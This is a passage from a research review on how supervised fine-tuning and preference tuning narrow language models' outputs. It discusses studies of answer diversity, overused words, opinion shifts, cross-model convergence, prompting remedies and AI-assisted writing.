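Karouzos and colleagues' contradiction classifier still found more contradictions than agreements among Think's answers, so the PRISM result does not mean that Think took the same side 78% more often. Think may have kept several positions while wording them similarly, or it may have been inconsistent, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two. Instruct's answers agreed more often than they contradicted each other, which is better evidence that its range of positions had shrunk.

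On TruthfulQA, a narrow range of answers is good if those answers are true. But when Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each question, every model did worse than with its single most likely answer. They attribute this to models confidently repeating misconceptions.

### How much to blame preference tuning

The Olmo 3 figures don't show that preference tuning reduces diversity less than supervised fine-tuning does, because DPO, the preference-tuning step, came second and could remove only the diversity that was left. It removed about a tenth of that diversity in the Think model and more than a third in the Instruct model. A fair comparison would also need a version in which DPO came first, which the study doesn't include.

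Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on the effects of earlier preference tuning, as the first section noted. That may have happened here, because the example answers came from finished models, including GPT models that OpenAI had trained using human preferences.

An older experiment gives some support to this idea. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised models with RLHF models built on the same base model, LLaMA 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity in wording, meaning and logic. For summaries of Reddit posts, RLHF greatly reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt and made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike. But the RLHF models performed better than the supervised ones on unfamiliar kinds of input, which gave developers a good reason to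 accept the loss of variety.

Skobelev and colleagues point out that Kirk and colleagues also tested models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful difference in diversity. The supervised summarizer had imitated summaries by Reddit users, while the supervised instruction-following model had imitated text-davinci-003, an already tuned assistant. RLHF may therefore have had little variety left to remove from the instruction-following model, just as DPO had little left to remove in Think. This is only a possible explanation, because the tasks differ in other ways too.

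In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separated the effects of the training stages. Supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its complete outputs, so which stage causes the collapse may depend on the measure used.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar difference between the effects of the tuning stages in two other open families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. They asked the models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, and introduced each request with 100 different phrases, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to more formal ones. The base models' answers depended heavily on the phrase, so one wording might favour 7 and another 1. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the wordings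 gave the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one of the phrases. DPO and reinforcement learning then made the most likely answers in that distribution even more likely. The pattern was weaker for numbers from 1 to 500, where the later stages did not concentrate probability in the same way.

This loss matters for homogenization because real users word their requests differently, and with a base model those differences alone would make the answers vary. Samanta and colleagues' results suggest that supervised fine-tuning removes much of this variety, at least for random choices.

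### Variety among good answers

Some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained for instructions with strict format requirements and 57% to 64% for mathematics. For code, 38% remained on one set of problems and under 10% on another, so most of the variety lost in code came from programs that didn't work.

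The trade-off between variety and quality is starker for stories, which have no correct answer. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct, but their stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of direct comparisons. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety and won only about half its comparisons. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also a tuned assistant, so its judgments may reflect the same preferences that made the stories similar. But such a high win rate probably reflects real improvement too, and each reader would be better off with the less varied models.

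Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that researchers should measure only useful variety. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they always gave the same outputs. The score was

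$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs sampled}}$$

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. The base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and the tuned model writes 28, of which only 14 are different. The base model scores 0.25 and the tuned model 0.44 if the score is the share of all 32 programs that are both valid and different, even though only the tuned model produces duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Preference-tuned models scored higher than supervised models, which scored higher than base models. But among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the supervised ones.

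For 100 creative-writing prompts, the score for each pair of texts was the product of their two quality values and their dissimilarity (1 minus their similarity). Two weak stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a similarity of 0.1 score $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.14$. Two strong ones with a quality of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.5 score $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.41$. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than supervised models. Their texts varied less in content but more in wording.

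One person who samples 32 programs and keeps the best ones gets more distinct working programs from a preference-tuned model. But homogenization concerns 32 people who each take one answer, and it depends on how often their answers match once they discard the bad ones. By that measure, Shypula and colleagues' programming results still suggest that preference tuning reduces diversity.

Narrowing isn't universal, either. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with people. For three of the four models, two answers from the same model to questions from three large opinion surveys matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. On programming problems, the ratio of similarity between a model's programs to similarity between people's programs ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

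Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on people's answers. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level of variety on all three surveys, whether they had started above or below it. An assistant that gives a narrow range of answers can thus learn to vary them again on a particular task if the examples are varied. The experiment doesn't show whether it would also become more varied on other tasks, or how much variety preference tuning had removed.

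### Where overused words come from

AI assistants are known for favouring words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", which have become more common in scientific papers. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to trace this habit to preference tuning. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the finished assistant, and had each write the rest.

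The assistant used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51, an increase of over 8,000%, although the starting figure represents only one or two occurrences. The assistant used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it also used 813 of those words more than the human writers did. The base model had learned from human text but did not favor these words as strongly, so something in post-training must have added or strengthened the preference.

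To test whether raters' taste explains why the assistant uses certain words so often, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained many more of these words. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, of which 52.4% were for the abstract with more of the words.

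If raters really have such a preference, it is large enough to matter. In the formula from the previous section, a 52.4% preference between two equally likely answers makes the tuned model choose the favoured one 72% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, and 99.99% of the time with $\beta = 0.01$. (These figures apply to whole abstracts, which differed in many words, so the effect on any single word would be smaller.)

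The evidence for the preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but it tests whether 52.4% differs from zero rather than from the 50% expected from guessing. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that guessing could easily produce.

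Participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to them. In their earlier experiment with 201 people in India, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), texts containing "delve" also seemed to put people off. By then, "delve" was notorious as a sign of AI writing. Raters who worked before ChatGPT became famous might have liked the word, but it is hard to find out from new experiments.

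Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) are more cautious about causes in a larger comparison, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, which used 42,000 medical abstracts and six model families. They measured the share of 50-word passages that contained a given word, and looked for words that the assistant used more than both people and its own base model. They then took the assistant's excess over the base model and subtracted any excess of the base model over people. If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the assistant's, the result is 8 points minus 2, or 6 points.

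"Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" scored high on this measure. But base models overused "suggest" about as much as assistants did, so post-training isn't needed to explain its overuse. In five of the six families, the assistant's overall word use was closer to people's than the base model's was. When only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted, the base model was closer in four families.

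The "preference shift" that Juzek and colleagues measure includes the effects of all training after the base stage, including supervised fine-tuning, where a model could pick up "crucial" by imitation. There is therefore a strong case that post-training causes much of the overuse, but not that raters' preferences do. Testing the versions of Olmo 3 from each stage in the same way would help separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the rest of post-training.

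### Whose opinions tuned models express

Training can also change which opinions a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. Base models came closest to people with low incomes and moderate to conservative views. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. A tuned model from AI21 resembled the base models, so tuning did not always have this effect. The OpenAI models included davinci and text-davinci-003, which have different base models, so the comparison has the same weakness as Padmakumar and He's experiment with writers.

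In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tested them repeatedly during training to follow the change as it happened. The 550 test questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the positions that models expressed, and the direction depended on the training examples. Training a Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly increased neutral answers but raised supportive ones by 15 points. These shifts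 matched the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then had minimal or no effect. That description fits some topics but not all. On climate change, support rose by only 1 point with DPO, but by 20 with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version.

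Bhatia and colleagues attribute the mostly small changes to the preference pairs. In both datasets, the winning and losing answers usually take similar positions and differ in style, length or tone. This fits the theory in the previous section, which implies that tuning should not change how often the model expresses each position if raters' choices don't favour one over another.

To test this explanation, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised one model's support for positions on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO barely changed it, whichever side was preferred, though a weaker KL penalty allowed larger changes. Preference tuning can change a model's opinions considerably, but the effect depends on the method and on whether the paired answers express different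 opinions.

The opinions a model expresses can change without becoming less diverse, as the ratings table in the first section illustrates. But both happen when a model learns to answer neutrally nearly every time. The model then favours neither side, but also seldom offers arguments for either.

### Asking for a different view

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily get another view by asking for it, but Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can make this harder. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural divide. For each of six divides, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which gave twelve training runs. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

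At intervals during training, the researchers asked the model new questions using two kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt showed the model's default, and the other described one side's principle and told the model to follow it. The researchers counted a model as steerable on a question only if it could follow each side's principle.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' default almost at once. Well before the end of the first pass through the training data, they chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even if they had favored the other side before training. Steerability declined more slowly but kept falling as training continued. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it gave the trained side's answer regardless of which side the prompt specified.

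The models stayed steerable for longer when they answered in their own words. Some could still argue for the opposing side after they had stopped choosing it from a list, though this ability also declined with further training. Tests that use only multiple-choice questions may therefore exaggerate how quickly users lose access to other views.

Supervised fine-tuning produced the same losses, so they are not specific to preference tuning. The preference data was also more extreme than most real data. In the standard setup, every comparison favoured the same side, whereas real raters might split 60/40.

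Dierking and colleagues then tested whether steering failed because the models were unable to give the other side's answer or because they refused to. They described one side's principle and asked the models which of two answers expressed it. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed this test, so refusal explained only a small part of the problem.

Dierking and colleagues restored the ability in Llama models that had almost entirely lost it by briefly training them to recognize which answer belonged to which side. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, which may account for some of the improvement. The models still mostly gave the trained side's answer by default, so users who didn't ask for another view would see no difference. To make the default answers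 more varied, Dierking and colleagues propose a separate training method, stance-distribution matching, in which developers set how often each view should appear.

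## Whether different assistants give the same answers

Even if each assistant gives a narrow range of answers, a population that uses several assistants can keep its variety if those ranges differ. Suppose there are five equally popular assistants, and each always gives one answer. If the five answers are different, two randomly chosen users get the same one a fifth of the time. If all five assistants give the same answer, every user gets it, even after switching assistants.

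In theory, preference tuning can make different assistants' answers either more or less alike. In the earlier typicality bias example, tuning turned a 60/40 split between two equally good jokes into about 94/6. If two developers' starting models both have that 60/40 split, tuning raises the chance that their assistants tell the same joke from 52% to 89%. But if one starting model tells the first joke 55% of the time and the other model tells it 45% of the time, tuning moves those shares to 79% and 21%, and the chance of a match falls from about 50% to 33%. Researchers therefore have to compare the assistants' answers directly.

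### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 as test prompts. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They measured the similarity between answers by the cosine between their embeddings, which has a maximum of 1.

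When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2.

Some answers matched word for word. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different companies, but both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" to sell phone cases.

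In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions, they saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### What a reanalysis changed

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the finding of two groups and the meaning of the 0.8 threshold. They repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The two-dimensional map captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so it could easily hide smaller groups. They then had a language model record what each of the 750 answers compared time to.

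A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other images appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers gave several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, where 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned anything to do with weaving.

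This corrects the description, but answers with one dominant idea are hardly more varied than answers with two. Of the 617 newer answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% gave the river. If two people each got one of these answers at random, both would get a river 72% of the time.

Answers about time were unusually uniform, though. Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen eleven other topics in advance, including love, food and the Internet, and most produced more varied answers. On average across all twelve topics, a topic's most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

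The objection to the threshold is more serious. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor express different ideas, but both are short English sentences about time, so their embeddings are close anyway. Comparing them with answers to unrelated prompts makes any two relevant answers look alike. A more cautiously worded version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls those unrelated pairs only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. When they identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings, the median similarity was 0.72, and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. When they had a language model label the ideas, the median was 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8.

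In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this remaining excess as real. But it is weak evidence about different assistants, because the 61.2% describes answers from the same model, sampled with a setting meant to increase variety. The figure also seems to be a share of per-prompt averages, not of individual pairs. For different assistants, it is better to compare their averages of 0.71 to 0.82 with the 0.70 to 0.72 typical of different ideas. By that standard, the most similar pairs of models converge, while the least similar pairs are barely closer than two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

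Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinctive answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people writing independently.

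The original study has no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of human writers might favour that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and discarded them. The original study still shows that models from competing companies often favour the same idea, but testing whether they do so more than people would requires human answers.

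### Counting distinct answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, avoid the problem of the similarity threshold by counting distinct answers with a classifier trained on human judgements of whether two answers are essentially the same. In a small test with ten prompts, 50 answers from one randomly chosen model included an average of 35.9 distinct ones. When the 50 answers came from 18 models in four families, the average was 36.6.

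Mixing models therefore added almost no distinct answers, although it raised the average quality of the answers. However, the models were told to list as many answers as they could, which discourages each model from repeating itself. When people ask for one answer at a time, each model repeats itself more, so using a second assistant could add more variety.

On about 70% of a larger set of 1,000 prompts, one model produced a clearly better range of answers than all the others. The best model varied from prompt to prompt, so a user would have to know in advance which assistant to ask for each one.

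### Comparisons with people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests. *PNAS Nexus* published a later version as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). The tests ask for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, a chain of up to 20 associations from a starting word, and ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used one model from each of seven companies, so that models from the same company would not inflate the similarity.

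Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the third. As a group, the models were much less varied than the people. The table gives the preprint's average embedding distances between two models' responses and between two people's responses.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
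| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Some of the difference on the first test comes from the form of the responses. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which removed about half the gap but left a difference that is harder to dismiss. Secret AI use by some participants would have made the human figures too low, but data other researchers collected in person before chatbots were common gave broadly similar results.

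Comparisons between models and people can easily be unfair to the models. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticizes an earlier study for comparing one model's consistency across two runs with the agreement between two different people. Wenger and Kenett compared different models with different people, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to switch assistants. But each model got the same bare instructions, while each person drew on their own experience. The results therefore describe what happens when people hand over a task completely. Users who add their own details to a request may get more varied answers.

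Embedding distance is also a rough guide to what people consider similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 279 questions and found that their answers tended to share meaning but differ in wording. People also rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Their ratings correlated at only 0.40 with embedding similarity, compared with 0.61 for BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. With so few pairs, the margins of error overlap, so BLEU may not be better. But 0.40 is a low correlation for a measure that so much of this research relies on.

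### Comparisons with web search

For factual questions, the alternative to an assistant is often a search engine. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 different wordings for each. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped claims that implied one another. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, their measure of diversity is

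$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Like the Vendi Score, this gives an effective number, here of different claims, which falls if a few of them dominate.

The top 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more diverse, and probably more, because 40 pages were too few to cover its full range. The gap has been shrinking, as newer models in three of the four model families tended to make more varied claims than older ones. Giving models search results raised their scores by about 70% on average, but it helped more with topics about the United States than with topics about many other countries.

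Wright and colleagues scored each model separately, whereas the 40 web pages had many authors. A population that uses several assistants would see the models' claims combined, and if those claims differ, their range could match or exceed that of search. The comparison also favours search because hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic. The score doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, so part of the web's advantage may be errors.

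### Why assistants might converge

None of these comparisons shows that preference tuning makes assistants alike. Wenger suspects the cause is the training text, and told Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, that most models learn from "roughly the same data" scraped from the internet. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text from other models, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. Either explanation could account for the similarity without preference tuning.

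Jiang and colleagues also offer weak evidence that reward models could contribute to the similarity between assistants. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores tracked the average ratings less well among answers of similar quality. Assistants would converge if different companies' reward models scored the same answers higher among equally good ones. But correlations usually fall when researchers keep only cases with similar ratings, because less real variation is left to predict, so even a reward model with no special bias would show a drop.

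A direct test would measure how alike base models from several developers are, and then how alike the assistants made from them are. If tuning causes the convergence, the assistants should be more alike than their base models. Wenger and Kenett tested only finished assistants, and their other comparisons do not isolate the effect of tuning. For example, five Llama models were hardly more alike (average distance 0.441) than models from different companies (0.445).

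### Whether prompting restores variety

Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett tried to get more varied answers by raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but the models soon produced gibberish. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using 14 models. Below the few most likely next words, a model's ranking mixes sensible options with nonsense, so a higher temperature makes both more likely. The loss of variety also compounds over the length of an answer. In the paper's idealized model, if nearly every answer has to make sense, each point where the text could branch at least halves the share of possible answers that the language model effectively covers, leaving less than 0.1% after ten such points.

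However, the model can still give unusual answers. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues blocked only the nonsensical options during the first two steps of an answer, the answers became more varied than under any ordinary sampling setting they tried. A prompt might therefore draw out answers that random sampling misses.

One such prompt is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced typicality bias. A user who wants a joke asks for several, each with an estimate of its probability. Zhang and colleagues reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with a direct request. But Liu and colleagues found that asking for all the answers the model could produce worked about as well or better. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. On open-ended prompts,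 this plain request scored 10.0% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 11.0% with GPT-4o. Also asking for probabilities lowered the scores to 9.2% and 8.7%. Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for many answers at once, which lets each new answer depend on the earlier ones.

For a randomly chosen model, asking for a full list instead of single answers doubled the number of distinct answers among 50, from 13.7 to 27.8. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers further down a list tended to be worse. A list also makes users differ only if they choose differently from it, so if everyone gets much the same list and takes the first good idea, they end up as alike as before.

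Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request that still asked for a single answer, such as telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid whatever most language models would say. All five usually increased diversity as measured by embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the share of answers that could not be classified rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

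The rewordings spread out each model's own answers more than they separated the models' average answers, and by one of the three measures the differences between models did not reliably grow. Wenger and Kenett found a similar limit when they told models to be as bold and original as possible and promised $200 for the best score. The average distance between models on the object test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human average of 0.738. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts for creative problem-solving, also found that prompting made individual ideas more novel, but different models kept proposing similar solutions, mostly digital ones.

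Such prompts help only if somebody writes them. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also preserve variety during training, so that users don't have to find the right settings themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can add the instructions behind the scenes, which is much cheaper than retraining a model. But Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the more varied metaphors were any good, which a company would need to know before changing every user's answers.

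## Experiments on writing and editing

In most experiments, people who write with a tuned assistant produce texts that are more alike than those of people who write alone. Only Padmakumar and He also tested a base model, and essays written with it were not significantly more alike than essays written without AI. This is the best direct evidence that tuning contributes to homogenization, but the effect was small and the models are now years out of date.

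### A base model compared with a tuned one

The table shows the average similarity of essays on the same topic when the 38 writers worked alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with the tuned InstructGPT. It covers whole essays and lists of their key points.

| What was compared | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points, by overlapping wording | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Key points, by a language model's representation | 0.6305 | 0.6284 | 0.6437 |
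| Whole essays, by overlapping wording | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Whole essays, by a language model's representation | 0.6044 | 0.6130 | 0.6318 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those in both other groups in all four rows. In the first row, their similarity was 8% higher than that of essays written alone. The base model, GPT-3, had no significant effect, but it may still have had some. Taken at face value, the increase with GPT-3 was a third of the increase with InstructGPT in the first row, and between zero and just under a third in the others.

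Counting distinct ideas shows the size of the effect more clearly. Each group's 100 essays contained about 690 key points. At one of the thresholds Padmakumar and He tried for treating two points as the same, 94% were distinct when people wrote alone, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT group's essays therefore had about 44 fewer distinct points than the essays people wrote alone.

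GPT-3 and InstructGPT contributed similar amounts of text, about a third of the characters in an essay. Each time a writer asked for help, the model offered five possible continuations, and InstructGPT's five were nearly twice as similar to one another as GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11, measured by overlapping wording). Essays written with InstructGPT also repeated more phrases. "Keep up with the news" appeared 14 times, compared with 6 times when people wrote alone. But that phrase comes from the essay question, as do many of the other repeated phrases, such as "on animal welfare when humans". Some of the extra similarity therefore comes from the model repeating the question, which isn't really a loss of ideas.

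The passages people typed themselves did not become more alike. They repeated five-word phrases about as often in all three conditions, and the writers' own key points were equally similar whichever model they used. So InstructGPT seems to have homogenized the essays by adding similar text, without changing how people wrote the rest. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the assistant made them think alike, because we can't know what writers would have typed where they accepted a suggestion. Padmakumar and He also warn that people might change after using an assistant repeatedly, and the sessions in their study usually took less than an hour.

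With ten essays per topic in each condition, the results for single topics are unreliable. The overlap in the wording of key points differed significantly between InstructGPT and GPT-3 on five of the ten topics. It also differed significantly between GPT-3 and writing alone on five topics, even though those two conditions hardly differed overall. The tests probably find differences too easily, because they treat the essays' scores as independent even though the similarity of each pair of essays counts towards both scores.

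Even if the overall difference is real, preference tuning may not be its main cause. The two models also differed in supervised fine-tuning and probably in their base model. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than preference tuning did.

### Tests with newer models

No published experiment seems to have repeated the comparison with current models, although the released versions of Olmo 3 would make it possible.

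*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment, which used essay questions from the same *New York Times* series as Padmakumar and He. People wrote with no AI, with one general assistant or with two assistants that had different roles. The models included Claude Opus 4.6. AI help improved the essays, and ideas varied more among people with two assistants than among people with one. Every assistant was a tuned model, so the experiment did not measure the effect of tuning. The result suggests that how a product presents a tuned model affects how much its users converge. However, the number of assistants and their roles changed together, and either could explain the result.

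*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly compared words or ideas and ignored the structure of essays, such as how deep an argument goes and how its parts fit together. Two essays can make different points in the same order of claim, example and counterargument, and the scores in the table above would largely miss this similarity.

### Indian and American writers

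An assistant can also reduce differences between groups of people. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing one key.

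GPT-4o often suggested pizza or sushi when people wrote about their favourite food, and Christmas when they wrote about a festival. Indian writers took 53% of their characters from its suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans. The suggestions made essays from the same country more alike and made Indian writers' essays more like those of Americans. Some Indians described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might.

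The convergence between countries would reduce variety even if people within each country stayed as different from one another as before. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores 2 points apart on some measure of style. That gap adds 1 to the variance of the two groups combined. If the gap halves, it adds only 0.25.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test a base model, and these suggestions could have arisen without preference tuning. A base model trained mostly on Western text might also complete "my favourite festival is" with Christmas. In the researchers' preliminary tests, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions when the preceding text gave it an Indian context, so the problem was partly that the model made suggestions before the writer had provided much context.

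Some of the statistical claims are too strong. Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians changed accepted suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans did (63.5% against 59.4%), and infer that the suggestions suited Indians less. But they tested this by treating 200 resampled versions of the data as if each were a new observation. With the 260 actual tasks, the difference is less than one standard error. When comparing the similarity of essays, they also treated 1,104 pairs as independent, although the essays came from only 24 people.

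### Essays that take no side

People who let an assistant write most of their essay may also end up arguing for something other than their own view. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked, while the other 45 wrote without AI.

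About half of the 55 people with access used the model sparingly, for instance to look things up or get comments, and 12 refused to let it write any of their essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered the question with yes, no or neither. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. (This is a relative increase, of the kind that would turn 30% into 51%.)

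Random assignment doesn't prevent bias in this comparison, because people chose how heavily to use the model. Those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Suppose 22 of the 55 people (40%) had no firm view about money and happiness. If 15 of them and 12 of the other 33 became heavy users, 15 of the 27 heavy users (56%) would write neutral essays. That would be a relative rise of 39%, even if the model changed nobody's position.

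Comparing all 55 people with the 45 in the control group would avoid this problem. But if the model affected only heavy users, the average effect across all 55 would be about half as large, and a trial of 100 people would probably be too small to detect it. A better design would randomly assign some people to have the model write a full draft.

Selection probably doesn't explain everything. Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice, and somewhat less creative, than the control group rated theirs. Heavy users' essays also used half as many pronouns, which suggests that general claims had replaced personal experience. The neutral stance fits what is known about tuned models, which can learn to give balanced answers from supervised fine-tuning examples.

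The trial did not measure what people believed afterwards, so a neutral essay may not mean that its writer had become neutral. Preference tuning may miss the loss of voice, since the heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as people who had written alone. A developer who collected only satisfaction ratings would not notice it. On the project's website, Abdulhai and colleagues similarly argue that optimizing for preferences is not enough to preserve creativity and meaning.

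### AI revisions of finished essays

To avoid self-selection, Abdulhai and colleagues also studied how models revise human-written essays. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

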